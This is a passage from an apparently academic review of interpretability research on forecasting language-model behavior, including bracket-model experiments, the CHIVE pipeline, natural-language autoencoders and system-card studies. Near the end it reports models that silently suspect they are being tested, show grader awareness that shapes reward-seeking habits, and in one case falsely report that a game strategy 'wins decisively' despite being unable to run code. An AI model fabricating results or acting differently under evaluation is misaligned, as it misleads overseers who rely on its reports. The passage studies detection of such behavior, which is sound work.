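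The models' small size is a weaker explanation, because relevance patching worked on the same models, which means they contained usable information about the rule. Their size may still limit how far the results apply to larger models. Relevance patching had the advantage that each field was a recognizable group of words in the prompt, so the researchers could add up the scores for those words. Most audits would not offer this advantage, because an auditor who doesn't yet suspect a particular topic has no list of fields to score.

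A further experiment could test the SAE's features without using their labels. Researchers could first replace a model's activations with SAE reconstructions and check whether the model still follows its rule. If it does, they could switch off one feature at a time and record which changes in the input no longer affect the decision. If switching off certain features stopped a car's condition from affecting the decision, but only in models whose rule uses condition, this would show that the SAE had captured something relevant that the labels did not convey. If the model stopped following its rule when its activations were replaced, the reconstruction would have lost something the rule depends on before any label or agent was involved.

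## Forecasting behavior on inputs unlike the training data

*Pando* tested predictions on held-out inputs of the same kind as the examples, so an agent could do well with a rule that would fail on other kinds of input. Forecasting behavior on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs can expose such a rule. Li and colleagues made these forecasts for hundreds of small models, and their method for examining the models' internals makes neither the linear nor the sparse assumption.

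### Counting and nesting

The main experiment uses 270 Transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They have one to three layers, and each reads a string of brackets and judges whether it is valid. Let *n* be the length of the string, and let *o(j)* and *c(j)* be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among its first *j* symbols. The counting rule accepts the string if the totals match:

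o(n) = c(n)

The nesting rule also requires that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones along the way:

o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j from 1 to n

Every training string satisfied both rules or neither, so a model could learn either rule. All 270 models reached at least 99 percent accuracy on new strings of this kind. The researchers then tested them on 1,000 strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in an improper order, such as "())(". The counting rule accepts this string because it has two of each bracket, but the nesting rule rejects it because the second closing bracket has no earlier opening bracket left to match.

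Sixty-six models accepted every test string, as the counting rule requires. Twenty-eight rejected at least 90 percent of them, but only three rejected them all. In the most extreme cases, changing just the order of the training data or the random starting weights shifted the share of rejected strings by more than 90 percentage points. Accuracy on familiar strings did not predict these differences.

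Eighteen of the one-layer models followed a third rule, which the researchers had not expected. These models accepted any test string that began with an opening bracket.

| String | Where it occurs | Counting | Nesting | First symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | Training and test of familiar strings | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| ((() | Training and test of familiar strings | Invalid | Invalid | Valid |
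|)( | OOD test only | Valid | Invalid | Valid |
| ))(( | OOD test only | Valid | Invalid | Invalid |

The first-symbol rule gives the same answer as counting on "())(" and the same answer as nesting on "))((". These eighteen models would have looked like counters if all the test strings had begun with an opening bracket, and like nesters if all had begun with a closing bracket. About 55 percent of the actual test strings began with a closing bracket, so the models rejected about 55 percent. That figure alone might suggest models that switch between the two planned rules. The researchers found the third rule when they compared the models' answers string by string and found a group whose answers were nearly identical.

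Researchers need a list of rival rules to choose test inputs on which those rules disagree, and the test may not distinguish a rule that is missing from the list from the listed ones. A forecast can therefore depend on an assumption even if the tool does not look for directions or sparse features.

The first-symbol rule can't be all that these models learned, because it wrongly accepts familiar strings such as "((()". Li and colleagues suggest that the rule is left over from early in training, and that the models suppress it on familiar strings but not on new ones. As evidence, they note that the rule survived only in models trained without weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and that many one-layer models seem to go through a phase of using it before they switch to counting.

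But a single rule would give the same answers: accept a string if its totals match and it begins with an opening bracket. This rule is correct on every familiar string. The totals always match in the test strings, so the rule's answer there depends only on the first symbol. Every possible string is either familiar or of the test kind, so we can't distinguish the two accounts by forecasting the models' answers, although an experiment on the models' internals might distinguish them.

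### Attention patterns on familiar strings

An attention head lets a model use information from earlier positions when processing the current one. It gives each position a weight, and the weights add up to one. The bracket models produce their output at a marker after the last bracket, so the researchers recorded the weight *a(j)* that each head gives to symbol *j* from that marker.

They call symbol *j* a violation if closing brackets outnumber opening ones at that point. A head tracks violations on a string if some threshold *t* separates violations from the other symbols:

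a(j) ≥ t exactly when o(j) < c(j)

A head also counts as tracking violations if it instead gives the higher weights to all the other symbols. In the familiar string "()))", the last two symbols are violations, so a head that favors violations gives both more weight than the first two. Li and colleagues call a head hierarchical if it tracks violations on at least 80 percent of the familiar strings that contain both kinds of symbol.

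They forecast that a model with at least one hierarchical head will follow the nesting rule. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96 percent of those with such a head rejected most of the test strings. But about a third of the models that rejected most test strings had no such head, so the forecast missed them.

The researchers also tried two other forecasts. One used a classifier trained on 15 simple attention statistics, such as the largest weight, without reference to violations. The other used only training settings (the number of layers, the number of heads and the amount of weight decay) and nothing from inside the models. Each score below is the chance that a forecast ranks a randomly chosen nesting model above a randomly chosen other model, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

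| Basis of the forecast | Test models chosen at random | Test models with the same depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings | 0.95 | 0.54 |

On randomly chosen models, the training settings alone, such as the number of layers and the amount of weight decay, gave the best forecast, without any information about attention patterns.

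The last column puts the settings at a disadvantage. The models in each of its test groups differ only in the number of heads, which had no significant effect on the rule they learned, so forecasts based on the settings could hardly beat guessing. The column still shows that attention patterns contain information that the settings lack. The attention-based scores are lower there, probably because the groups leave out one-layer models, which are easy to forecast because they never have a hierarchical head and never learn to nest.

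The idea of a hierarchical head also added little to the accuracy of the forecasts, since the classifier used no information about violations and was slightly more accurate. But the classifier needed other models whose behavior on the test strings was already known, whereas a person who understands the nesting rule could have proposed the connection with hierarchical heads in advance.

### Questions in English

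A second experiment used 79 models that turn statements into questions. These models have about 19 million parameters, compared with at most 153,000 in the bracket models. Given "My dog does like the ravens that do dance", a model should write "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" It could do this by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front. In the training sentences these are the same word. But for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", the first rule produces a question that begins with "Doesn't", and the second produces one that begins with "Does".

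Li and colleagues looked for attention heads that gave more than a fifth of their attention to the main clause's auxiliary in at least 80 percent of familiar sentences. Of the 79 models, 59 had such a head, and 76 percent of those 59 preferred the main-clause rule on the new sentences. Models with such a head made up 85 percent of all those that preferred the rule, so about 53 of the 79 preferred it. The chance that a model prefers the rule is therefore about 67 percent overall, 76 percent if it has such a head, and 40 percent if it doesn't. Checking for the head is useful, but far from a reliable way to forecast a single model's behavior.

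The name "Main Auxiliary-Detecting head" also goes beyond the evidence used to identify the head. In the familiar sentences, the main clause's auxiliary is always the first auxiliary, so a head that attends to it might be detecting either property. The forecast still works to some extent because the attention pattern is more common in models that turn out to favor the main-clause rule, whichever property the head detects.

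### Patterns that suppress the rule they predict

If models use hierarchical heads to handle nesting, removing those heads' attention patterns should make the models worse at it. The researchers tested this by forcing every head in the bracket models to spread its attention evenly over all earlier symbols. The result depended on which of two types of hierarchical head a model had.

A violation-detecting head always attends more to violations. A sign-matching head does so only if the last bracket is itself a violation, and otherwise attends more to the other symbols. The last bracket is never a violation in the test strings, because their totals match at the end. Both types of head were associated with the nesting rule. When the researchers flattened attention, models with violation-detecting heads rejected fewer of the test strings, as expected. Models with sign-matching heads rejected more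 of them, so the attention patterns of these heads had been working against the nesting rule, even though the presence of the heads predicted it.

Flattening one head at a time gave the same result, and so did replacing each head's attention with its average pattern. In the models that write questions, neither kind of change moved the average preference for the main-clause rule by more than one percentage point.

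However, the finding about suppression depends on sorting the heads by their behavior on the test strings. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings consistently favored violations on the test strings. When the researchers instead sorted heads by their behavior on familiar strings, the only information a forecaster would have, flattening attention tended to reduce nesting for both types of head. The patterns behind the actual forecasts may therefore have been closer to the mechanism than the main result suggests. The experiment still shows that a pattern can correlate with a rule across many models while hindering it within each one.

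It also shows a weakness in intervention tests. Flattening all the attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 percent on average, and the accuracy a model lost on those strings correlated only weakly (0.24) with the effect on the test strings. A researcher who had intervened only on familiar strings might have concluded that the attention patterns hardly mattered.

### Forecasting correct answers from causal variables

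In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) viewed causal evidence more favorably. They studied one large model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, and tried to predict which of its answers to unfamiliar inputs were correct. Their forecasts differed from those of Li and colleagues, who predicted a model's behavior before running it on any test input. Huang and colleagues ran the model on each test input, then used its activations, and usually its answer, to judge whether the answer was right.

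One of their tasks is to name the person mentioned only once in a sentence such as "Anna and Ben were working at the office. Ben decided to give a pen to". Earlier research had proposed that models solve it by computing an intermediate variable, the position of the unrepeated name, which here is "first". The researchers located this variable with the base-and-source swap from causal abstraction, restricted to linear maps and to familiar inputs that the model had answered correctly:

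r_new = (I − QᵀQ) r_base + QᵀQ r_source

The rows of *Q* are perpendicular unit vectors, and *QᵀQ* picks out the part of an activation *r* that lies in the subspace they span. Training adjusts *Q* until copying this part changes the answer in the way the proposed variable requires.

Counterfactual simulation then applies the same swap to a new input. Suppose the new sentence contains the names of Chinese poets, and the model answers with the first name. The researchers copy the located part of its activation into the model's runs on *k* familiar sentences. If that part really encodes "first", the model should now give the first name in each of those sentences. The score is the share of swaps in which it does:

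score(x) = (1/k) Σᵢ [answer to sentence i after the swap is the name at the position implied by the answer to x]

A low score suggests that the model did not use its usual method on the new sentence, so its answer is more likely to be wrong. Another version of the score uses probabilities instead of this count.

The second method, value probing, takes less computation. A linear classifier learns to distinguish "first" from "second" within the subspace, and its confidence in the more likely value is the score for a new input. The confidence should be low if the activation falls between the two groups. Unlike an ordinary probe for correctness, neither method needs examples of wrong answers once researchers have located the variable.

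The other four tasks were to judge whether a price falls within a range, name the country of a city, answer multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and obey an instruction not to reveal knowledge of Harry Potter. For each task, the researchers made two changes that should not affect the right answer but lowered the model's accuracy. The table shows one change per task, with scores on the same scale as before. "Confidence" is the best of several measures based on the probabilities of the model's output.

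| Task and change | Confidence | Correctness probe on the last prompt token | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names: Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Prices: different currency symbol | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Cities: different examples in the prompt | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Multiple choice: extra option that asserts an answer | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter: longer passages | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |

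Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes. Value probing was usually worse, and scored only 0.611 on the Chinese names. Testing the methods only on familiar inputs would have been misleading. The correctness probe beat simulation on the original price questions, 0.955 to 0.907, but fell to 0.627 when the currency symbol changed. The probe had apparently learned something that correlated with correct answers only in the original format.

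Reading activations in the right place explains only part of simulation's advantage. A correctness probe applied to the located price variables scored 0.693 after the currency change, well below simulation. Swapping a value and observing the effect seems to provide information that a classifier trained on the same part of the activation does not capture.

But the answer that a state firmly imposes on other inputs may be wrong. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026), which applies both methods to a model that judges computer programs, therefore treats whether the program works and whether the model's verdict is right as separate targets.

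### Whether the located variables are linear

The causal variables in these experiments are linear subspaces by construction, because *Q* can only select a set of directions. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this and note that the scoring formula for simulation would also work with a non-linear method of locating variables, but they did not try one. Value probing adds a second linear requirement, that flat boundaries separate the variable's values within the subspace. Neither method needs an SAE or assumes that few features are active.

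Huang and colleagues trained *Q* on common American names, and the same subspace separated right from wrong answers almost perfectly with the names of ancient Chinese poets. This is still some evidence that this particular variable has a linear form, since a lookup table would probably not have worked so well on the new names. The flexible maps of Sutter and colleagues, which fitted even random networks, did badly on unfamiliar names.

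However, the tasks are a poor sample for testing the linear assumption in general. The researchers took them from earlier work that had already found at least part of a mechanism, so a variable that linear methods could not locate would have had little chance of being included. A better comparison would use the same familiar inputs to locate each variable with both a linear and a non-linear map, then test which map gives better forecasts when the inputs change. Better forecasts from the linear map only on variables already known to be linear would be little evidence about the others. Researchers would have good reason to doubt that a linear subspace captures a variable if the non-linear map gave better forecasts for it and continued to do so with unfamiliar names and formats.

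### A predicted error in counting characters

The next forecast came from an account that includes both curves and sparse features. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens, not visible lines, so it must compute how many characters the current line contains, compare this with the width of earlier lines, and determine whether the next word will fit.

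The researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95 percent of their variation. A linear probe explained 98.5 percent of the variance in the count, but that didn't mean the model stored the count along a straight line. Replacing the average for the true count with the average for another count, within those six dimensions, changed where the model put the line break.

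Several attention heads then compare the count with the line's width. Their weights rotate the curve for the current count so that each point lines up with a slightly larger width. Each head therefore attends strongly to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. The heads respond most at different distances from the end of the line, and together they give a precise estimate of the space left. Near the output, the model stores the remaining space and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, where a flat boundary separates the cases that need a line break from the rest.

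The researchers examined what the counting heads did in other kinds of text to find an input that would disrupt this process. In code diffs, where "@@" serves as a divider, some heads that normally attend to the previous line break attended to "@@" instead. The researchers reasoned that putting "@@" in ordinary prose might disrupt the model's estimate of the line's length.

The researchers inserted the pair of characters into a sentence about aluminum without changing the length of the line. The counting heads attended to the pair, and the model no longer predicted the line break as before. Most of the 180 pairs they tested in the same places had only a moderate effect. The few that strongly disrupted the prediction were mostly pairs used in code, such as ">>" and "}}", and pairs that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to disrupt it more. These comparisons make it unlikely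 that just any odd insertion would have had the same effect.

Of the three studies, this comes closest to forecasting a specific failure from a mechanism. But the forecast relied mainly on where the heads attended and very little on the curve. Someone who thought the model stored the count as ten separate features could have made the same prediction. Gurnee and colleagues found ten such features, with two active for most counts, and could rebuild the curve from them quite accurately. They treat the features and the curve as two descriptions of the same thing. The forecast's success supports the claim about the heads much more than it favors either description.

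The sparse features gave the researchers a starting point for finding the mechanism, even though they later found the curve a simpler description of the counting. Their first attempts used probes without features and went badly, because they did not yet know that the model tracked line width and character count separately, or where to look for either quantity.

### Instrumentalists and realists

Li and colleagues take an instrumentalist position, on which a successful forecast is enough. They defend it with a comparison from genetics, where researchers can link red hair to a person's response to painkillers without supposing that the hair causes the response. Hierarchical heads might similarly be a side effect of learning to nest.

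An instrumentalist can fairly claim that these heads help predict how a bracket model will behave, but the training settings predict it better when those settings differ between models. If only the forecast matters, there is no reason to prefer an internal pattern to a fact about training or to the model's stated confidence. Looking inside the model is then justified only when it yields forecasts that these more easily obtained sources can't match. It does so for the bracket models with identical depth and weight decay, and for most of the changed inputs in the work of Huang and colleagues.

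Realists, who also want an interpretation to describe the mechanism inside the model that produces the behavior, can respond that a correlation is not guaranteed to hold when conditions change again. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that observation can establish only an association between a component and a behavior, and that claims about what an edit would do require interventions. On this view, the attention patterns in the bracket models are promising clues, but it would be a mistake to call them the models' way of handling nesting.

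*Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) treats forecasting as a test of realist claims. If an interpretation describes a real mechanism, it should predict behavior when researchers preserve that mechanism and break the shortcuts that could imitate it. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, illustrate this with a translation model whose training data contains only male doctors and no other men. A neuron that leads the model to choose a masculine word could represent either "doctor" or "male". Both readings predict the same behavior on the training data, but different behavior on a sentence about a female doctor.

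This argument works for the neuron because the rival readings predict different behavior, but not for the eighteen first-symbol models, where a leftover heuristic and a single combined rule predict the same answer to every string. A realist will think at most one of these accounts describes what happens inside the models. An instrumentalist who cares only about the models' answers can use whichever account is more convenient. The curve and the ten features of Gurnee and colleagues raise a similar question, but in that case both descriptions may be true.

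The best evidence for realists comes from Huang and colleagues, who found that the variables a model used to produce its answers generally predicted its behavior on unfamiliar inputs better than other parts of its activations did. However, some representations in early layers strongly affected the answer but were poor predictors of whether it was correct, probably because the model computed them successfully even when it made a mistake later. In the bracket models, a pattern could predict behavior well without supporting the rule.

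The realist can claim from these forecasts that certain linear subspaces play a causal role in certain tasks, but neither side can infer that models in general store concepts as directions. The narrower claim may also have limits, because a direction that seems to represent gender on familiar data might stop doing so on very different inputs, as Lee, Liu and colleagues warn.

### From toy models to large ones

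The bracket experiment used small models, which are enough to show that a pattern can predict a rule and suppress it, but not how often this happens in large language models. Li and colleagues trained 270 models and knew two rules in advance, while an auditor usually has one model and no list of rules. They expect single attention heads to matter less in larger models, where random differences between training runs also have less effect.

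The other two studies used large models from the start, but on narrow tasks that researchers could describe precisely. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* repeated part of the line-length study on openly available models and found that size alone does not determine how well a model predicts line breaks.

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) announced a harder test, a competition to forecast whether a model that has solved an olympiad problem will still solve most altered versions of it, such as one that changes the side lengths of a triangle. The organizers tried two simple methods on a model with eight billion parameters. A probe on the model's activations was right 58 percent of the time, and a classifier based on its confidence while reasoning was right 69 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. The uncertainties are about 8 and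 10 percentage points, respectively, so the probe may be no better than chance, and the classifier may be no better than the probe. The organizers must also choose the alterations in advance, so a model that passes could still depend on a shortcut that works on all of them.

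## Explaining behavior that nobody planted

In August 2026, Karvonen and colleagues tested interpretability tools on natural behaviors, with no planted target or preselected task. Their automated pipeline, CHIVE, looks for unexpected behavior in a model's answers to ordinary prompts, then runs experiments to find its cause. Nobody had fine-tuned these models to behave oddly, so a tool can't succeed by detecting traces of narrow fine-tuning.

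### From an odd answer to a tested cause

CHIVE first samples 30 answers to each prompt. Most prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and flags behavior that seems unexpected and occurs in at least 30 percent of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question that identifies the behavior in a single answer, which stays the same throughout the investigation. An agent then edits the prompt, samples 30 new answers and measures how often the behavior still occurs. It runs about 10 to 15 of these experiments per behavior and writes an explanation. The researchers keep the investigation only if a judge gives the evidence at least 8 out of 10.

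One prompt asked Gemma 3 27B to explain an animation script that contained this function:

```
function randomNum(max, min) {
  return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
}
```

The call randomNum(10, 2) picks a whole number from 0 to 9 and adds 2, so the result is between 2 and 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and it got the function's range wrong in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed the two parameters to *a* and *b*, the error appeared in only 1 of 30 answers.

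Other edits tested rival explanations. The error was just as common when the agent removed the rest of the script, so the surrounding code was not responsible. Adding a comment that explained what the parameters do reduced the error rate only to 73 percent. With the parameter names *upper* and *lower*, the rate was still 57 percent. But replacing just one of the original names reduced it to 17 percent or less, so the error depends mostly on the two names appearing together.

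The written explanations may be partly wrong, so Karvonen and colleagues base their evaluation only on the measured results. Each investigation provides up to four claims that a certain edit would change how often the behavior occurs by at least 30 percentage points. Write *r(x)* for the rate on the original prompt and *r(x′)* for the rate on the edited one. A claim counts as

true if |r(x′) − r(x)| ≥ 0.50, and false if |r(x′) − r(x)| ≤ 0.15

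and the researchers discard anything in between. The false claims are plausible, because the agent considered each of them worth testing. After removing vague causes, edits that changed several things at once and results that did not repeat, the researchers had 1,294 claims about Gemma and 1,497 about a smaller model, Qwen3 8B.

### No gain over reading the transcript

A predictor agent received a transcript and a claim and estimated the probability that the claim was true. It could also query an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE up to five times. The table shows the results for Gemma with predictors from three companies. The scores use the same scale as the forecasts for the bracket models, on which 0.5 is no better than guessing.

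| What the predictor had | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved on the transcript alone, and two of them made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The tools did not help on Qwen3 8B either, with Opus as the predictor. Allowing more requests or more token positions made no real difference, and neither did an overnight run in which Claude Fable 5 tried to find better prompts and settings for each tool. The result was also the same on all 4,433 claims about Gemma before quality filtering.

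The predictors did use the tools' output, and it sometimes helped. In an earlier run, Gemma had recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. The predictor had to estimate the probability that Gemma would change its advice if the prompt specified that the chatbot must reply in natural language. The NLA's descriptions contained no sign that Gemma distinguished models that generate text from those that don't, so the predictor lowered its estimate from 0.50 to 0.25. This was correct, because adding the requirement didn't change Gemma's advice.

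In another case, Gemma looked up the Twitch channel "xqc" for a user who had not named one. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly predicted that changing the default would have no effect. Across all the claims, the NLA made Opus more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. This lowered its accuracy on true claims from 73 to 63 percent and raised it on false claims from 74 to 81 percent.

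The tools' output almost always described both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the behavior, but it hardly ever connected them. In a sample of 479 true claims, the causal link appeared in the NLA's output for only three, or 0.6 percent. Looking at every token instead of only those the predictor had chosen raised this to 1.2 percent. Vaguer hints appeared for 47 percent of the true claims and 30 percent of the false ones, but adding them to the estimates of a predictor that had the transcript raised the score by only 0.001.

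### Concepts that stand out

The same kinds of tools had helped auditors find planted behaviors. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that narrow fine-tuning adds content that is absent from the prompt, so an auditor can succeed by looking for whatever seems out of place. With the secret-keeping Taboo models, one good strategy was to read the activations at the start of the assistant's turn and look for a concept that had not appeared in the conversation. The 2025 Anthropic model with a hidden objective is another clear example. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that when it added chocolate to a recipe, NLAs sometimes described this as a known bias of reward models, though nobody had mentioned reward models.

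The cause of Gemma's coding error, by contrast, is visible in the prompt. A tool that reports the names *max* and *min* gives the predictor only information it can already read there. The predictor needs to know whether those names contribute to the error.

This explanation is plausible and fits the low scores of several tools on Szablewski and colleagues' integrated models. But auditing games differ from CHIVE in the task as well as the model. An auditor has to come up with a hypothesis, while CHIVE's predictor is given one to judge. A tool that suggests topics could therefore help the auditor but be useless to the predictor, whether or not anyone planted the behavior.

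Researchers could separate the two explanations by writing claims of the same kind about a model organism. One claim about the submarine model might be that replacing "war" with "diplomacy" in a prompt would stop it from mentioning submarines. If the tools helped with such claims but not with claims about natural behaviors, the likely reason would be that the submarine behavior was planted. If they helped with neither, their success in auditing games probably came from suggesting hypotheses.

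### Whether the linear assumption is to blame

Non-linear storage of concepts is unlikely to be the main reason the SAE failed on natural behaviors. If the model stored the relevant concepts non-linearly, the two non-linear readers, activation oracles and NLAs, should have had an advantage, but they had none. The explanation is also unlikely because the tools' output showed that they could usually identify the relevant concepts.

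The result doesn't support the linear assumption either. All three tools may have failed because they read activations from the original prompt, while each claim is about the difference between *r(x′)* and *r(x)*. A tool could describe every concept in Gemma's activations correctly, including names that suggest a range and a mistaken upper limit, without showing what Gemma would say if the names were different.

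The two names together cause far more errors than the sum of their separate effects, but this is only weak evidence of non-linear storage. The same pattern would appear if Gemma added up evidence that the names are limits and made the mistake whenever the total passed a threshold. Gemma could also store "these are the limits of a range" as a single direction.

Karvonen and colleagues offer several explanations. Activations may not contain enough information about causes, in which case a tool would need access to the model's weights or circuits. *Pando* gives this some support, because gradient methods improved predictions there while SAEs and the logit lens did not. Or activations may contain the information but current tools fail to report it, and training the tools on CHIVE's experiments could help. The predictors may also need better instructions, although the overnight search makes this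 less likely.

Another of their experiments bears on whether the activations contain the information. They trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how edits would change their own behavior and each other's. After training on the same 23,944 examples, each model predicted its own behavior no better than the other model did. A model that reads its own transcript computes activations much like those that produced the answer, so it should have had an advantage if these contained causal information in an easily usable form. The researchers caution that an advantage might appear only with more training data.

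Researchers could test the linear assumption by training two readers on CHIVE's claims. Both would receive the original activations and a description of the edit, but one could compute only weighted sums of the activations. If the unrestricted reader outperformed a predictor given the transcript and the linear reader did not, non-linear storage would become a serious explanation. Testing both readers on new kinds of edits would help rule out that the unrestricted one had just learned to guess from the description.

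The existing experiment has limits that matter for any of these explanations, including that the predictors had read-only access, which excluded some of the tools most likely to reveal causes. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) studied a single intervention and argues that activation methods can add to written reasoning by identifying which representations carry the intervention's effect. It also found that reconstructing activations more accurately did not necessarily reconstruct behavior more accurately, which is a reason to doubt that the training objective of SAEs and NLAs measures their usefulness.

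Nobody knows the highest score a predictor could achieve, because some effects may be impossible to predict without trying the edit. The test also covers only causes that a change to the prompt can reveal. An agent read the prompt before proposing every edit, so a cause that no reader would suspect could never become a claim. This favors the predictor that has only the transcript.

In one check, the tools did not help even on difficult claims. When Qwen3 8B wrote out its reasoning before answering, the transcript-only predictor scored 0.87. Its score fell to 0.78 on the 933 claims it was unsure about, and the tools still provided no gain. But the causes in these claims were also ones that somebody had already thought of.

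### Hypotheses from natural-language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues propose using NLAs mainly to suggest causes that nobody has thought of. They applied NLAs to Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and several of their case studies concern behavior that nobody planted.

An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case it answered in Russian, and the NLA's explanations had referred to Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" did not stop the model from answering in Russian. In five such transcripts, each with a different language, the explanations repeatedly mentioned the language the model was about to use and rarely any other foreign language. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples with the prompt translated into English but the answer left in the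 original language.

In another case, a user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. The right answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 while reading the problem. Using a separate method that estimates the effects of SAE features from gradients, the researchers found features for numbers ending in 91 on the original problem. They also found that the model relied more on this earlier answer than on the tool's result.

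For a rhyming couplet about a carrot, the explanations suggested that the model had chosen "rabbit" as its last word before it began the second line. To test this, the researchers replaced the references to rabbits in the explanation with references to mice. They converted both versions back into activations with the reconstructor (AR), took the difference

Δ = AR(edited text) − AR(original text)

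and added a scaled copy of it to the model's activation at the end of the first line. The new line ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time. An NLA can read activations non-linearly, but this test of its explanation adds a vector to an activation, just as ordinary steering does. Its partial success is evidence that moving the activation in that direction influences the rhyme, but it does not show that the plan is stored only as a direction.

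Karvonen and colleagues doubt that these discoveries required an NLA. They wrote descriptions of four behaviors from the case studies without giving the causes, and asked two models for five hypotheses each. Both models' training data ended before the NLA paper appeared. A judge checked whether any hypothesis matched the reported cause. The researchers repeated this ten times for each behavior and model.

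| Behavior | Cause reported in the NLA case study | Cause among Opus 4.1's first three guesses | Cause among Opus 4.5's first three guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in the wrong language | Translated prompts paired with untranslated answers | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Ignores the tool's result | The model had already worked out the answer | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Completes a couplet | The model planned the rhyme in advance | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
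| Repeats an answer that its own reasoning contradicts | The model had memorized a wrong answer in training | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The comparison somewhat favors the guessers. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes, so they may have included helpful details without meaning to. The guessers may also have known of other researchers' finding that an earlier Claude model planned its rhymes. An investigator with a list of guesses still has to decide which one to check, while the persistent references to Russian gave the researchers a particular reason to search the training data.

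Still, the results suggest that someone who had seen only the behavior might have come up with the same hypotheses. A stronger test would give one group of investigators an NLA and another only the transcripts, and compare how quickly each found and confirmed the cause of a behavior that neither had seen before.

### Unspoken suspicion in system cards

When developers release a model, they often publish a system card, a report on its abilities and risks. Some developers use interpretability to look for things that the model doesn't express. Karvonen and colleagues point to the system cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026. Both cover questions with no known answer, such as whether a model suspects that it is being tested but doesn't mention it, and their statements about how far to trust the tools are mostly hedged. The researchers regard CHIVE as a stand-in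 for such cases, and poor results on it as a bad sign for how the tools perform in them. But an unspoken suspicion may be hard to isolate by editing a prompt, so CHIVE may not be a close stand-in.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked NLA readings of test awareness indirectly. They took readings at 50 tokens in each of Opus 4.6's transcripts and marked the transcript if any explanation indicated that the model thought it was being tested. They marked 2 of 50 transcripts of real coding work, and both were conversations about designing tests. They marked more than 5 percent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never said it suspected a test. Rewriting test prompts to look more realistic tended to reduce the readings and never increased them.

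They also steered the model toward or away from test awareness, and the readings changed accordingly. This evidence is weakened by the fact that the steering vector was part of the activations the NLA then read, so the readings might have changed simply because the NLA could detect the vector. The other comparisons don't have this problem, but an NLA could also respond to a prompt's resemblance to a benchmark even if the model concluded nothing from it. The researchers tried to exclude such cases from their count, and they recommend using the readings only to compare conditions. In a test that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, the readings indicated awareness less often than the model's own text did, partly because 50 tokens cover little of a long answer.

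Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 measured test awareness with linear vectors, with an NLA, and by asking the model afterward how likely it was that the conversation had been a test. These measures were only weakly correlated. Anthropic suggests that they may capture different aspects of awareness or may be noisy or flawed, and without a known answer it is hard to tell which.

The work on grader awareness, meaning signs that a model represents how someone will score its work during training, is more informative about the tools' assumptions. In coding tasks, NLA readings of grader awareness broadly agreed with linear vectors made by comparing prompts that mention grading with similar prompts that don't. SAEs could not measure it. Anthropic suspects that its SAEs lacked suitable features or that its method of interpreting features was inadequate. Because the linear vectors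 did track the NLA readings, the SAEs' failure is weak evidence against the linear assumption and is better explained by gaps in the SAEs' features or labels.

The researchers then steered the model away from grader awareness, which made it less likely to present small decisions as judgment calls, draw attention to its own good conduct or announce that it had followed instructions. It also earned less reward. A change in behavior is better evidence than agreement between readings, because the vectors could have agreed with the NLA without affecting the model's behavior. Making the training prompts look more like real use also reduced these habits but lowered the NLA readings only modestly, so grader awareness is probably not the only cause of the habits. The experiments used a different version of the model from the one released.

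Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes a model that rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that one strategy "wins decisively" in its runs, although it had no way to run code. The NLA's explanations of the model's activations at that point described the results as invented. Anyone who knew the model couldn't run code could have caught the false report without an NLA. The explanations add only the suggestion that the model knew the report was false, which nobody can check against the transcript. The activations came from an early version of the model.

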